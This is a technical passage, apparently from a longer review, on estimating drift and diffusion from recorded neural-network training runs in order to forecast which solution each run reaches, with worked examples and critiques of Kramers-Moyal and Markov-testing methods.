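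Another option is to predict the network's internal representations. A common method records a layer's activations on a set of inputs and tabulates how similar they are for each pair of inputs. Two networks with the same table count as having the same representation. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the table, but neither does any rotation of the activations, so this criterion can be too lenient. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, train a two-layer "student" network to imitate a "teacher" of the same shape. In their theory, the student goes through a plateau on which its first-layer weights are a rotated version of the teacher's. The tables computed from the first-layer neurons' weighted sums are then identical for the two networks, even though no student neuron corresponds to a teacher neuron yet and the student reproduces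 only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function.

The most meaningful label is the algorithm that the network has learned, but it is also the hardest to assign. Small arithmetic tasks make this label almost measurable, because test accuracy separates networks that have memorised the training examples from those that can work out the answer, even though both have the same training accuracy. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on six operations modulo 97. The runs passed 98% test accuracy on four operations and never exceeded 78% on the other two, so any threshold between those values gives the same labels. These results are less useful as a forecasting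 problem, because the same four operations succeeded at all six learning rates, so the task fixed the outcome and the random seed changed only the timing.

| Comparison | Effect of relabelling neurons | Effect of rescaling weights |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | Changes it | Changes it |
| Barrier without matching | Can create one | Can create one |
| Barrier after matching | None, if the matching succeeds | Can create one |
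| Shared test errors | None | None |
| Similarity of representations | None | Changes it if neurons scale by different factors |
| Algorithm learned | None | None |

### Why the loss is not enough

Only a handful of variables can stand in for the weights, whatever the estimator. A histogram with ten cells per axis, for example, has 1,000 cells for three variables but ten billion for ten. The loss is the natural first choice because training scripts already record it.

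The one-parameter loss L = ¼(x² − 1)² has two mirror-image valleys, at −1 and +1, and a hilltop at 0. Positions with equal loss can have different slopes, so the current loss alone doesn't determine the loss's drift. If the noise is also symmetric, the future losses of a run at 0.5 have the same distribution as those of a run at −0.5, so no amount of loss data can show which valley a run is in.

Recording u = x² instead solves the first problem but not the second. With constant diffusion D, Itô's rule (the chain rule for stochastic equations) gives u a drift of 2u − 2u² + 2D and a diffusion of 4Du. Both depend only on u, so u has the Markov property and its Fokker-Planck equation is exact. We can use this equation to compute how quickly runs leave the hilltop, but not which way they go. Predicting the direction requires recording a variable that differs between the two sides, such as x itself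 or the network's output on an input where the two solutions disagree.

A histogram can also have two peaks when the system has only one basin. Omanovic, van Hooft and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic bimodality reflects enhanced variability in the clear-cloudy transition rather than bistability*, studied 15 winters of infrared radiation measurements from Svalbard, which cluster around a clear-sky value and a cloudy one. The estimated drift had a single stable point, between the two peaks. The diffusion was largest near that point, so the system spent little time there. They also showed that passing a variable with one Gaussian peak through a steep S-shaped function can produce two peaks. Test accuracy also flattens out at both ends, so a histogram of accuracies with two peaks is weak evidence for two basins.

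### Summary statistics that obey their own equations

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, work out when a summary of the weights obeys an equation of its own. Let u(θ) be a smooth function of the weights. Expanding one SGD step to second order and averaging over batches gives, per unit of training time,

drift of u = −∇u·∇L + (η/2) Tr(Σ∇²u)

diffusion of u = (η/2) ∇uᵀΣ∇u

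Both expressions depend on all the weights. The equations close if, as the number of weights grows, both expressions become functions of u alone, with an error that vanishes uniformly over all weight vectors whose u lies in a bounded region. Ben Arous and colleagues study SGD that uses a fresh example at every step. They prove that under this condition, and some bounds on the gradients and their noise, the path of u converges to the solution of a Langevin equation with these functions as coefficients.

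In their simplest example, each data point is a noisy n × n matrix λvvᵀ + W, where v is a hidden unit vector, λ is the signal strength and W has random Gaussian entries. SGD adjusts a vector x so that xxᵀ fits the data. Two statistics suffice: the overlap m = x·v, and r², the squared length of the part of x perpendicular to v. With η = 1/n, they follow

dm/dt = 4m(λ − m² − r²)

dr²/dt = −8(m² + r²)(r² − 1)

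There is no random term, because the random changes average out over the roughly n steps that m and r² take to change visibly. Ben Arous and colleagues call this the ballistic phase. Batch noise still matters, because the drift term with Σ contributes the 1 in the last bracket. Without that 1, r² would shrink to zero instead of settling at 1. If λ is above 1, m settles at +√(λ − 1) or −√(λ − 1), two mirror-image solutions with equal loss. If λ is below 1, m goes to zero and SGD doesn't find the hidden vector.

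A random start has an m of order 1/√n, which is zero as far as the ballistic equations can resolve, and at m = 0 they predict no movement at all. Magnifying by √n shows what happens there. The rescaled overlap z = √n·m obeys

dz = 4(λ − 1)z dt + 2√2 dW

This is the diffusive phase. For λ above 1, the run is near an unstable equilibrium, and noise helps determine the sign of the final overlap. At λ = 1.2, the noise contributes five times as much variance to this outcome as the random start does, so a run that starts one standard deviation above zero ends positive with a probability of only 67%. Once z has grown to the order of √n, the ballistic equations apply and the rest of the run is nearly deterministic.

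In two other examples the signs of the starting weights almost entirely determine the outcome, so a forecast made at the first step would be nearly certain. A network with two hidden neurons, trained to tell two Gaussian clouds of points apart, needs seven statistics. It reaches the optimal classifier from half of all random starts, and from the other half it stalls at one that misclassifies half of the data. The proportions in 200 simulated runs agreed with this. In a version of the exclusive-or problem with four hidden neurons and 22 statistics, only 3 in 32 starts lead to the optimum. The exclusive-or network has 24 stable solutions, one for each ordering of its four neurons. They are all the same classifier, so a forecast should count them as one outcome.

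Closure works in these problems because the data are simple. The clouds are Gaussian, so all directions are interchangeable except the one or two that separate the classes, and those are known in advance. For photographs or text, the directions that matter are not known in advance.

Closure can also break down partway through a run. Zhou and colleagues let the width of their student and teacher grow in proportion to the input dimension, so the number of overlaps between pairs of neurons grows without limit. Early in training, the overlaps have a Gaussian distribution, and two kinds of average over them obey closed equations. For a network with 400 hidden neurons, these equations predict the test loss closely up to the plateau. Then individual student neurons begin to align with individual teacher neurons, some overlaps become large, and the Gaussian assumption fails. Zhou and colleagues can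 still estimate when this begins, but they have no closed low-dimensional equations for the rest of training, when neurons take on their final roles.

### Directions in weight space

If no suitable statistics are known, one can project the weights onto a few directions instead. The top Hessian eigenvectors seem a poor choice, because the weights move a lot along them but mostly jitter from one side of the loss valley to the other, while the progress happens in other directions. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that the gradient soon comes to lie mostly in the space these eigenvectors span, and suggested that learning may happen there. But in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks that switched from SGD to updates within that space stopped reducing the loss. Updates with that part removed worked as well as ordinary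 SGD, though training from scratch this way often diverged at large learning rates. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that the top directions are mainly useful for explaining how sharpness changes.

Hessian directions also differ between runs. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) shows that in two-layer networks that classify Gaussian clusters, the second layer's top Hessian directions depend on which solution the run converges to. Coordinates measured along each run's own directions may therefore not be comparable between runs.

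*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that training worked nearly as well as usual when confined to subspaces of a few hundred to about 1,000 dimensions, chosen by how the final weights respond to changes in the starting weights. These subspaces are a small part of the weight space, but they have far too many dimensions for a histogram.

Studies of grokking arrive at much smaller numbers. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a run's snapshots vary most. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), two to six components were enough to rebuild the trained network to 95% of its accuracy, even for a network with 2.2 million parameters. Some networks needed more than 30 to reach 99%. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), four to eight components gave over 90% test accuracy on three tasks at once. Xu found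 that a single component accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance of the attention weights over a run.

Much of the concentration these percentages measure would be there without any learning. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that a long random walk in very many dimensions, with no loss and no drift, has about 61% of its variance in the first component and about 80% in the first two. Its coordinate along each component traces a smooth cosine curve, which is easy to mistake for a steady drift. The concentration in the grokking runs was 5 to 20 standard deviations higher than in the random walks Xu compared them with, so random motion doesn't explain all of it.

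After the networks had memorised the training data, Xu confined their updates to 16 leading components, and none of 12 runs grokked. Confining the updates to 16 random directions was just as harmful, so the result isn't specific to the leading components. It does show that grokking depends on movement outside those components, which a record of only those 16 coordinates would not capture.

### Axes that already contain the outcome

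The grokking studies that rebuilt trained networks fitted their axes to the whole trajectory, including the last snapshot, so the axes would naturally rebuild the endpoint. This is fine for describing a finished run, but it invalidates a forecast, because the axes already contain information about the outcome.

Suppose training were a pure random walk of 1,000 steps in a million dimensions. Let two runs, A and B, start at the same point, and draw an axis through their endpoints. Projected onto this axis, A is almost always on A's side and B on B's side after only ten steps. This is because each endpoint is the sum of all the steps in its run, including the first ten, and unrelated steps are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions. The early separation doesn't mean the outcome is predictable after 1% of training, because the first ten steps have no bearing on the other 990. A third run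 projected onto the same axis falls on either side by chance.

Fitting the axes on one set of runs, freezing them, and testing the forecast on other runs keeps the outcome from leaking into the axes. Frozen axes only make sense for runs that share the same starting weights, because neurons with the same role have different indices under another initialisation. Distances to a run's own endpoint and Hessian directions computed at its final weights also leak the outcome.

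A milder form of the problem arises with any quantity judged over the whole run. Xu measured how much the weights change when two batches swap places in the training order. This quantity grew at least 513-fold in the runs that grokked and at most 47-fold in those that didn't, but the two sets of curves overlapped before grokking. Xu concludes that growth in this quantity is necessary for grokking but does not predict which runs will grok.

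### Memory and how to test for it

Leaving variables out creates memory. Suppose that a hidden variable y pushes the recorded variable x:

dx = y dt, dy = −κy dt + noise

The solution for y is the sum of all its past kicks, each multiplied by e^(−κs), where s is the time since the kick. If we record only x, we can estimate the present push from how x has been moving, so the past of x helps predict its future and the Markov property fails. If x hardly changes over a time 1/κ, the memory is too short to notice. Giorgini (2026) states more generally in *Score-Based Modeling of Effective Langevin Dynamics* that dropping variables usually produces memory terms and time-correlated noise, and that a memoryless reduced model assumes the dropped variables are faster than the kept ones.

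SGD often violates the assumption that the dropped variables relax quickly. Most directions are nearly flat, and perturbations along them take very many steps to fade, so most of the dropped variables are slow. They make the prediction worse only to the extent that the drift or diffusion of the recorded variables depends on them.

The standard check uses the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation. For a Markov process and three successive times, it relates the transition probabilities by

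P(x₃ | x₁) = ∫ P(x₃ | x₂) P(x₂ | x₁) dx₂

The probability of a long transition is the product of the probabilities of two shorter ones, summed over the intermediate states. We can test this with recorded training runs.

1. Divide the range of the recorded variable into cells and choose a lag τ.
2. For each cell, count what share of the runs in it at time t are in each cell at t + τ. Do the same from t + τ to t + 2τ. This gives two transition matrices.
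3. Multiply the two matrices. The product is the prediction for the whole interval 2τ if there is no memory.
4. Count the transitions from t to t + 2τ directly.
5. Compare the two results, allowing for sampling error, and repeat for other times and lags.

Suppose there are two cells, low and high, and half of the runs in each never leave, while the other half switch with a probability of 50% in every interval. Over one interval, 75% of runs stay where they are. The prediction for two intervals is therefore that 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of runs will be in their starting cell. The direct count is 75%, because the runs that never move are still there. With 1,000 runs in each cell, the direct count has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the prediction's error of 12.5 points is obvious.

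Most published tests pool data from all times in one long record, which is only valid if the transition probabilities don't change over time. They change during training, so each transition matrix has to be estimated from many runs at the same training time.

Omanovic and colleagues ran the test on their radiation data with 100 cells. At a lag of ten minutes, the predictions matched the observations in the middle cells but not in the outer ones. A longer lag would have hidden more of the memory, but it made the changes less Gaussian, which weakened the case for a drift-diffusion model. The fitted equation reproduced the two-peaked histogram, but its correlations decayed in about 11 hours, compared with about 24 in the observations. A model of training with a similar error could predict the right shape for the density but the wrong times for crossings between valleys.

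A failed test rules out the Markov property, as *Coupled and Hidden Degrees of Freedom in Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2020) points out, but a passed test does not prove it. Kleinhans, Friedrich and colleagues (2007), in *Markov properties in presence of measurement noise*, describe a more direct check of whether the probabilities of the next value, given the present one, change when the previous value is also known. They also show that the measurement can cause a failure. Adding noise to a Markov process gives it memory, and so does rounding its values into cells. The loss on a single batch is a noisy measurement of this kind, so it is better to record the loss on a large fixed set of examples.

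Neither check reveals whether a variable carries the outcome. In the mirror-image example, x² would pass both at any lag, given fine enough cells.

If the Markov property fails, Siegert, Friedrich and Peinke recommend adding another observable (*Analysis of data sets of stochastic systems*). For an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, the obvious first choice is those averages, projected onto the recorded directions. But each added variable multiplies the number of cells by about ten, and the same runs have to supply data for all of them.

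## Estimating drift and diffusion from recorded runs

Once the variables are chosen, drift and diffusion can be estimated mostly by averaging. The estimated drift at a value x is the runs' average movement in a short interval after each recorded moment near x, divided by the length of the interval. The spread of these movements around their average gives the diffusion. *Finite sampling interval effects in Kramers-Moyal analysis* (Lade, 2009) lists earlier uses of the method on brain signals, heartbeats, traffic, finance and turbulence. The method is harder to apply to training than to most of these, because drift and diffusion change during training and each run usually passes through the decisive region only once.

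The procedure is as follows.

1. Train many copies of the network and record x every few steps. Set some of the runs aside for testing.
2. Choose a lag τ and find how much x changed over each interval of that length.
3. Group the changes by the value of x at which they started, and compute the mean and variance of each group.
4. Repeat this for several lags, and correct for the error that a long lag causes.
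5. Check from the fourth moment of the changes that they resemble diffusion.
6. Put an error bar on every estimate.
7. Simulate the fitted equation and compare it with the runs set aside.

### Means and variances of the changes

Let Δx be the change in x over the lag τ. The estimates at x are

A(x) ≈ ⟨Δx⟩ / τ

D(x) ≈ (⟨Δx²⟩ − ⟨Δx⟩²) / 2τ

where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over all recorded changes that started near x. For *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023), researchers estimated a diffusion coefficient in much this way. They started more than 10,000 copies of a small network from one solution, trained each on different random samples, and measured how far the hidden layer's response to an input had rotated. Half the slope of the mean squared angle against time was the diffusion coefficient. (The "drift" in the title is this random wandering.)

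Two common ways to decide what counts as near x are dividing the range into bins and kernel smoothing, which averages over all the changes but gives more weight to those that started closer to x. In *kramersmoyal*, Rydin Gorjão and Meirinhos (2019) describe a software package for the kernel version, which they consider more accurate than a histogram. They warn that estimates are poor where data are scarce, usually at the edges of the recorded range. If the loss has two valleys, data are also scarce at the hilltop between them.

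The width of the bin or kernel also affects the estimated drift. In *Extended Kramers-Moyal analysis applied to optical trapping* (2012), Honisch, Friedrich and colleagues found that a standard rule for the kernel width often gave drift slopes that were too shallow, and that a kernel about a quarter narrower gave better results. At a hilltop, a slope that is too shallow makes runs appear to leave more slowly than they do.

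### A worked example of the lag

Suppose x changes at each step by −ηλx plus independent noise of variance η²Σ, with η = 0.1, λ = 1 and Σ = 1. The drift is then −x and the diffusion ηΣ/2 is 0.05. After n steps, a run that started at x is on average at 0.9ⁿx. Dividing the average change by the elapsed time 0.1n gives an estimated drift of −x(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(0.1n). The variance of the changes can be calculated in the same way.

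| Steps between records | Estimated drift slope (true value 1) | Estimated diffusion (true value 0.05) | False term if the squared drift is left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.050x² |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.023 | 0.212x² |
| 50 | 0.199 | 0.005 | 0.099x² |

In ten steps, a run covers 65% of the distance to the bottom and slows down on the way, so its average speed is lower than its starting speed. In 50 steps, it reaches the bottom and stays there for most of the interval. The diffusion estimate falls because the pull towards the bottom limits how far the runs spread.

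The last column gives the diffusion estimated from ⟨Δx²⟩ without subtracting ⟨Δx⟩². Runs that start far from the bottom drift a long way during the lag, and this drift inflates the estimate. With a lag of ten steps and a starting point two standard deviations from the bottom (x = 0.46), the estimate is 0.068, about three times the value at the bottom. The noise therefore seems to grow with distance from the bottom, although it is the same everywhere.

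With a lag of one step, the false term is the squared slope that Ignashin and colleagues add to the diffusion to correct the long-run spread of SGD. Whether to subtract it therefore depends on which equation the estimates are for, and it must be subtracted for the standard Fokker-Planck equation.

If the lag is much longer than the time over which the process depends on its starting point, the estimates contain no information about the true coefficients. *On low-sampling-rate Kramers-Moyal coefficients* (2010) examines this limit. The final position no longer depends on the starting point x, so the average change is the long-run mean minus x. Honisch and colleagues note that every settled Langevin process then looks like one with a linear drift and a quadratic diffusion. This could badly mislead a study of runs that hop between equal valleys at −1 and +1. If the lag is longer than the time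 between hops, the estimated drift points to 0 from both sides, so the hilltop looks like the only stable point.

### Correcting for the lag

Lade showed how to calculate what any given drift and diffusion would look like at a finite lag. Let W(x′, t) be the average of (x(t) − x)ⁿ over runs that start at x′. It obeys

∂W/∂t = A(x′) ∂W/∂x′ + D(x′) ∂²W/∂x′²

and starts as (x′ − x)ⁿ at t = 0. The value at x′ = x and t = τ is the nth moment that an experiment with lag τ would measure. For a linear drift −kx, the equation gives an apparent slope of (1 − e^(−kτ))/τ.

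Honisch and Friedrich (2011), in *Estimation of Kramers-Moyal coefficients at low sampling rates*, guess a drift and a diffusion, compute the moments these would produce at the recorded lags, and adjust the guess until the computed moments match the measured ones, giving less weight to uncertain measurements. In one test, they simulated a process with drift −x and diffusion 1 and kept ten million points, one per relaxation time. The uncorrected estimates were a drift of about −0.63x and a diffusion of 0.43 + 0.2x². The corrected estimates were −0.997x and 0.9995 + 0.0003x². The method also worked on a process whose potential has two valleys, without assuming a formula for the drift.

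A very long lag destroys information that the correction needs. In the 50-step row of the table, the measured slope is 0.199, and the largest possible at that lag is 0.2, so a measurement error of half a percent would be enough to change the corrected slope from about 1 to infinity. With a million simulated points, Honisch and colleagues found that diffusion estimates broke down at a lag of about 2.5 relaxation times and drift-slope estimates at about 5, which are roughly 25 and 50 steps in the worked example.

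As with the exact match for a parabola, the corrected values for SGD differ slightly from −L′ and ηΣ/2. The correction changes the ten-step slope from 0.651 to 1.054 and gives a diffusion of 0.055. These values are right for a Fokker-Planck equation in continuous time, while 1 and 0.05 are right for a simulation that advances one SGD step at a time.

A lag can also be too short. Honisch and colleagues tracked a plastic bead held in a laser beam and recorded its position about every 0.25 milliseconds. The bead drags the surrounding water with it, which gives the motion a short memory. The Chapman-Kolmogorov test failed at a lag of one recording interval and passed at two, so they fitted the model to lags of two, three and four intervals. Including the shortest lag would have made the drift and diffusion estimates too small.

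Momentum also limits the choice of lag. An optimiser with a momentum of 0.9 carries each gradient forward for about ten steps, so the lag should be longer than that but shorter than the time a run takes to settle. In a sharp direction there may be no lag that meets both conditions, and then the momentum has to be one of the recorded variables.

### The fourth moment

A Fokker-Planck equation contains only drift and diffusion. To check whether they are enough, we usually estimate the fourth Kramers-Moyal coefficient, because by Pawula's theorem every coefficient beyond the second is zero if the fourth is. If x moves by many small kicks that add up, its changes over a short lag τ are Gaussian, and their fourth moment is three times the square of their variance. The variance is proportional to τ, so the fourth moment is proportional to τ². Dividing it by τ and letting τ shrink to zero therefore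 gives a fourth coefficient of zero. If x moves in rare jumps, the fourth moment is proportional to τ, so the fourth coefficient is not zero.

The lag used to measure changes in an SGD run can't be shorter than one step, so it is easier to check whether the changes are Gaussian, using the ratio of their fourth central moment to three times their squared variance. This ratio is 1 for a Gaussian. In the two-example problem of Li and colleagues, the noise at each step is a fixed amount up or down, so the ratio is 1/3 for one step and about 1 − 2/(3n) for n steps, or 0.93 for ten. At their learning rate of 0.005, a run takes about 100 steps to descend, so a lag of ten steps is long enough for the changes to be nearly Gaussian and short enough to measure the drift. At a learning rate of 0.1, the descent takes about five steps, and no lag meets both conditions.

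Even a true diffusion has a nonzero fourth coefficient when it is measured at a finite lag. Honisch and colleagues therefore compared the measured coefficient with their fitted model's prediction at each lag, and the two agreed except at the shortest lag. Rydin Gorjão and Meirinhos report growing evidence of nonzero higher coefficients in real data, often caused by jumps. A Fokker-Planck equation does not adequately describe such data. A ratio that stays well above 1 at long lags is a sign of heavy-tailed noise, which causes further problems in large models.

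### Error bars and the amount of data

The random part of a change over the lag τ has a variance of 2Dτ. Dividing the change by τ gives an estimate of the drift with variance 2D/τ, and averaging N independent estimates reduces this to 2D/(Nτ). Since Nτ is the total time T that the runs spend in the bin,

variance of the estimated drift = 2D/T

In the worked example, 2D is 0.1. A standard error of 0.01 needs T = 0.1/0.01² = 1,000, which is 10,000 steps inside one bin. If a run crosses the bin in 100 steps, the experiment needs 100 such runs for this bin.

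The lag drops out of the formula, so recording more often doesn't improve the drift estimate. Ten times as many records give ten times as many changes, but each measures the drift with ten times the variance. *Learning dynamical models from stochastic trajectories* (Ronceray, 2024) derives the same limit from information theory. A path carries at most A²/4D of information about its drift per unit time, however finely we record it. Near a hilltop the drift is close to zero, so paths there carry almost no information about it.

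Diffusion is much easier to estimate than drift. The relative standard error of a variance computed from N Gaussian changes is √(2/N), so 200 steps give the diffusion to within 10%, and the 10,000 steps above give it to within 1.4%. At x = 0.1, the drift moves a run by 0.01 per step and the noise moves it by about 0.1. Each step is therefore mostly noise, which is enough to indicate the size of the noise, but the drift can be measured only by averaging over many steps.

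The formula 2D/T assumes that all the networks at x have the same drift, but their drifts usually differ because the recorded variables leave out most of the weights. If the drift at x varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, then with 100 runs this variation alone gives a standard error of 0.01, however many steps each run contributes. Error bars should therefore come from leaving out or resampling whole runs. Treating steps as independent observations, or overlapping intervals as separate data, makes the error bars too small.

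If x is a projection of the weights, projecting the full gradient at a checkpoint gives the exact drift there. For a training set of 1,000 batches, this takes as much compute as 1,000 steps of SGD, a tenth of the 10,000 steps above. But this drift is for a single network, and the Fokker-Planck equation requires the average over all the networks that runs produce at x.

A curve fitted to the estimates needs error bars too. Honisch and colleagues compute the moments implied by the fitted model, add random errors of the measured size, refit the model, and repeat this many times. The spread of the refitted parameters gives the error bars. In a test on ten simulated recordings of a million points each, the method estimated an error of 0.0033 for the drift slope, and the actual spread between recordings was 0.0035. They call these error bars a lower bound, since they don't cover measurement noise,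 memory, coefficients that change over time or a badly chosen formula.

### Fitting functions instead of bins

Binning wastes data because it estimates the drift in each bin separately. The alternative is to choose a library of functions, such as 1, x, x² and x³, and use least squares to find the combination that best predicts Δx/τ. In the worked example, fitting the single function x to 10,000 steps gives the slope with a standard error of 0.044, which is an error of 0.01 in the drift at a typical distance of 0.23 from the bottom. Estimating the drift this precisely in each of ten bins would take 100,000 steps. The reduction in data depends on the true drift being close to some combination of the functions in the library.

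Neural networks can replace the library, though the limits on the data are the same. *Machine learning stochastic differential equations for the evolution of order parameters* (2024) describes one network for the drift and another for the diffusion, trained on the average changes and the squared changes of a single summary variable of a physical system.

Ronceray gives a rule for how much data a library of functions needs. The squared relative error of the estimated drift is about the number of coefficients divided by twice the information in the recording. He tested the rule on a simulated particle in a two-dimensional trap, where the fit has six coefficients. It predicted a squared error of 0.16, and the actual value was 0.15. To choose a library, he estimates the information each candidate captures, subtracts the standard error of that estimate, and picks the candidate with the highest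 result. Adding more functions beyond that mostly fits noise.

The rule also shows why the method works only with a few variables. The simplest polynomial drift with two stable points is a cubic. A general cubic drift has 4 coefficients in one dimension, 60 in three and 2,860 in ten, and an error of 10% requires information (measured in nats, about 1.4 bits each) of 50 times the number of coefficients. Ronceray handled a system of 25 interacting particles with only 25 frames because the particles were identical and every pair followed the same interaction law. Training runs would need a similar symmetry. Interchangeable neurons might provide one, but only for variables that treat all neurons alike.

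Ronceray and Anna Frishman developed a variant called stochastic force inference for recordings that contain measurement errors. If a random error makes one recorded value too high, the next will probably be lower, so the recording shows a pull back towards the middle that doesn't exist. Adding measurement noise of variance 0.005, about a tenth of the variance of x, to the worked example raises the estimated slope at a lag of one step from 1 to 1.78 and nearly doubles the estimated diffusion.

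Ordinary regression has this problem because it multiplies each change by the library functions evaluated at the start of the interval, and the measurement error there also affects the change. Stochastic force inference evaluates them at the midpoint of the interval instead, so the errors at the two ends cancel on average. The midpoint average captures only the net flow of runs, so the method subtracts the diffusion times the average gradient of each function to recover the full drift. In the noisy example this gives a slope of 0.87 if we know the true diffusion. The method requires smooth library functions, so it can't use bins.

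Recording the loss on a large fixed set of examples avoids the problem, so stochastic force inference is more useful for quantities that take too much compute to evaluate in full. The method doesn't change the amount of data needed, so it is also limited to a few dimensions unless a symmetry reduces that amount.

### Shuffled batches

All of these estimators assume that the noise at one step is independent of the noise at the next. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, note that this is the usual assumption in continuous-time models of SGD. Shuffled batches violate it because, at fixed weights, their gradient errors cancel over each pass through the data. An error in one direction therefore makes errors in the opposite direction slightly more likely later in the same pass.

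Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out the size of the effect. With M batches per epoch, the correlation between the noise at two steps that are h steps apart is

−(M − h) / (M(M − 1)), for h from 1 to M

They tested this on LeNet, a small image classifier with about 137,000 parameters, trained with 1,000 batches per epoch. The predicted correlation is negative and at most about 0.001 in magnitude, too small to see in a single direction, but the average over 5,000 directions followed the formula closely.

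These tiny correlations matter because there are so many of them. In a direction so flat that drift is negligible, adding them up gives the diffusion estimate at a longer lag. For a lag of a epochs, the estimate is the one-step value times 1 − a + a²/3 if a is at most 1, and times 1/(3a) if a is larger. The estimate is 10% too low at a lag of a tenth of an epoch and 42% too low at half an epoch. At ten epochs only 3% of the one-step value is left, because the noise from each complete epoch cancels and only the incomplete epochs at the two ends of the interval contribute.

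In steep directions, the loss pulls the weights back before the epoch ends, so the cancellation does not happen. Kühn and Rosenow put the boundary at a curvature of 3(1 − β)/(ηM), where β is the momentum, which is about 0.43 for their LeNet run. The weights spread as they would with independent noise in directions above this curvature, while in directions below it their spread is smaller and proportional to the curvature. Accounting for this smaller spread lowers the predicted fluctuation of the loss along the 5,000 steepest directions by 62%, compared with assuming equal spread in all directions.

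A diffusion measured over a few steps correctly describes those steps but overstates how far shuffled runs wander along flat directions over many epochs. One remedy is to draw each batch independently during the experiment, but the forecast then applies only to training done that way. Another is to measure changes over whole epochs. The noise that does not cancel over an epoch comes from the weights moving during it, and estimating this noise takes many runs because each run gives only one change per epoch.

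### Coefficients that change during training

Most of these methods were developed for processes whose drift and diffusion don't change over time, so that one long recording can replace many short ones. Lade assumes this throughout, and Rydin Gorjão and Meirinhos assume data that are stationary or nearly so. But during training, the curvature and the noise change, and often the learning rate does too.

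Kühn and Rosenow ran into a mild form of this problem after 100 epochs of training, when the loss had levelled off but the weights were still moving. Over the next 20 epochs, the weights moved almost linearly with time, so they subtracted the average velocity and analysed what was left. They warn that this becomes less accurate over longer periods. We can't simply remove the slow movement when forecasting the endpoint, because it is part of what we want to predict.

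The general solution is to divide training into time windows and estimate the coefficients separately in each. With 100-step windows and ten bins, reaching the earlier standard error of 0.01 takes 1,000 runs if the runs are spread evenly over the bins and each stays in its bin for the whole window. Shorter windows need more runs, and longer ones mix coefficients from different stages of training. A library that includes functions of time, such as t and tx, needs less data if the coefficients change smoothly.

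The effects of time and position can also be hard to separate. If all runs start from the same weights, they tend to reach a given x at about the same time. If x increases during training and the noise fades with time, the estimates will show weaker noise at larger x, and more data from the same starting point will not correct this. Separating the two effects requires runs that are at the same x at different times, or at different x at the same time.

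One way to arrange this is to save a checkpoint, make many copies, and continue each with different batches, as Schmid and Murray did with 256 copies to test their equations. This also provides data near a hilltop, where ordinary runs spend little time. But all the copies start with the same values for the weights that x leaves out, so their average movement gives the drift for only that one network. The estimate therefore needs many checkpoints from different runs, in the proportions in which ordinary runs reach x.

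### Testing the fitted equation

The last step is to simulate the fitted equation and compare it with data, but a close match can be misleading. Lade noticed that several studies with long sampling intervals reported excellent agreement between their simulations and the original data, even though the lag had distorted their coefficients. He explains that these studies simulated with a time step equal to the sampling interval, so the average change over that interval was right by construction, whatever the true coefficients were. A better test uses runs left out of the fit and lags longer than those in the fit.

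A jet of air in a wind tunnel may be the closest physical counterpart to a training run that can settle into one of several solutions. *Characterisation of a multistable turbulent wake* (Barlet, Bragança and colleagues, 2026) studied the jet behind two parallel bars, which has one, two or three preferred positions, depending on the gap between the bars, and switches between them unpredictably. The study fitted polynomials to the drift and diffusion of the jet's position, using a method that balances accuracy against the number of terms. When the jet had two preferred positions, the fitted drift had the form that theory predicts, and the fit also showed how the noise varied with position. A wind tunnel can run until the jet has switched many times, so one long recording covers both positions and the crossings between them. Training runs rarely or never switch between solutions, so the estimates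 have to come from many separate runs instead.

Giorgini compared Kramers-Moyal estimates with a method that starts from the long-run density of the data. In one dimension, the drift of a process that has settled to a density p is

A = D′ + D (log p)′

so the density and the diffusion together determine the drift. With more variables, a matrix called the mobility takes the place of D, and it also describes any steady circulation. The method first estimates the gradient of log p and then fits the mobility, so that the model reproduces how correlations in the data change from one lag to the next. It therefore doesn't need short lags, and the model has the right long-run density whatever the mobility is.

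In a two-dimensional test at the shortest recording interval, the Kramers-Moyal method estimated the drift more accurately than the new method, but the diffusion less accurately. Its errors rose quickly as the interval grew. Simulations of its fitted equation began to disagree with the data at an interval of 0.02, while those of the new method, with a fixed library for the mobility, still agreed at 0.2, about a fifth of the system's decorrelation time. In a test on a chain of twelve interacting spins, which has 36 variables, the new method's diffusion was about 10 times as accurate and its drift about 50 times as accurate at the shortest interval. At eight times that interval, the Kramers-Moyal simulations diverged. Both methods used libraries that contained the exact answer, and no such library is available for a neural network.

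Giorgini also tried a neural network in place of the library for the mobility. On the spin chain, it matched the correlations used in the fit nearly as well as the library did, but one component of its diffusion was wrong by 204%. The mistake was obvious in the correlation of the squared spin length, which was left out of the fit and where the network's error was about 100 times the library's. Agreement with the fitted quantities is therefore weak evidence that the coefficients are right.

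This approach is hard to use for predicting endpoints because it needs data from a process that has settled into its long-run density. When runs diverge toward different solutions early in training, they have not yet settled, and by the time they have, each is already in its final valley.

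## Computing which solution is reached

There are three ways to turn a fitted drift and diffusion into a forecast. The simplest is to simulate the fitted Langevin equation many times and count how many paths end at each solution. With only a few variables this takes almost no compute, and 10,000 paths give each solution's share with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The second is to solve the Fokker-Planck equation on a grid, starting from the density of runs at an early time. The third is to solve for the commitment probability, which gives the forecast for every starting value at once and makes it easiest to see how errors in the coefficients affect the forecast.

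### Which valley a run reaches first

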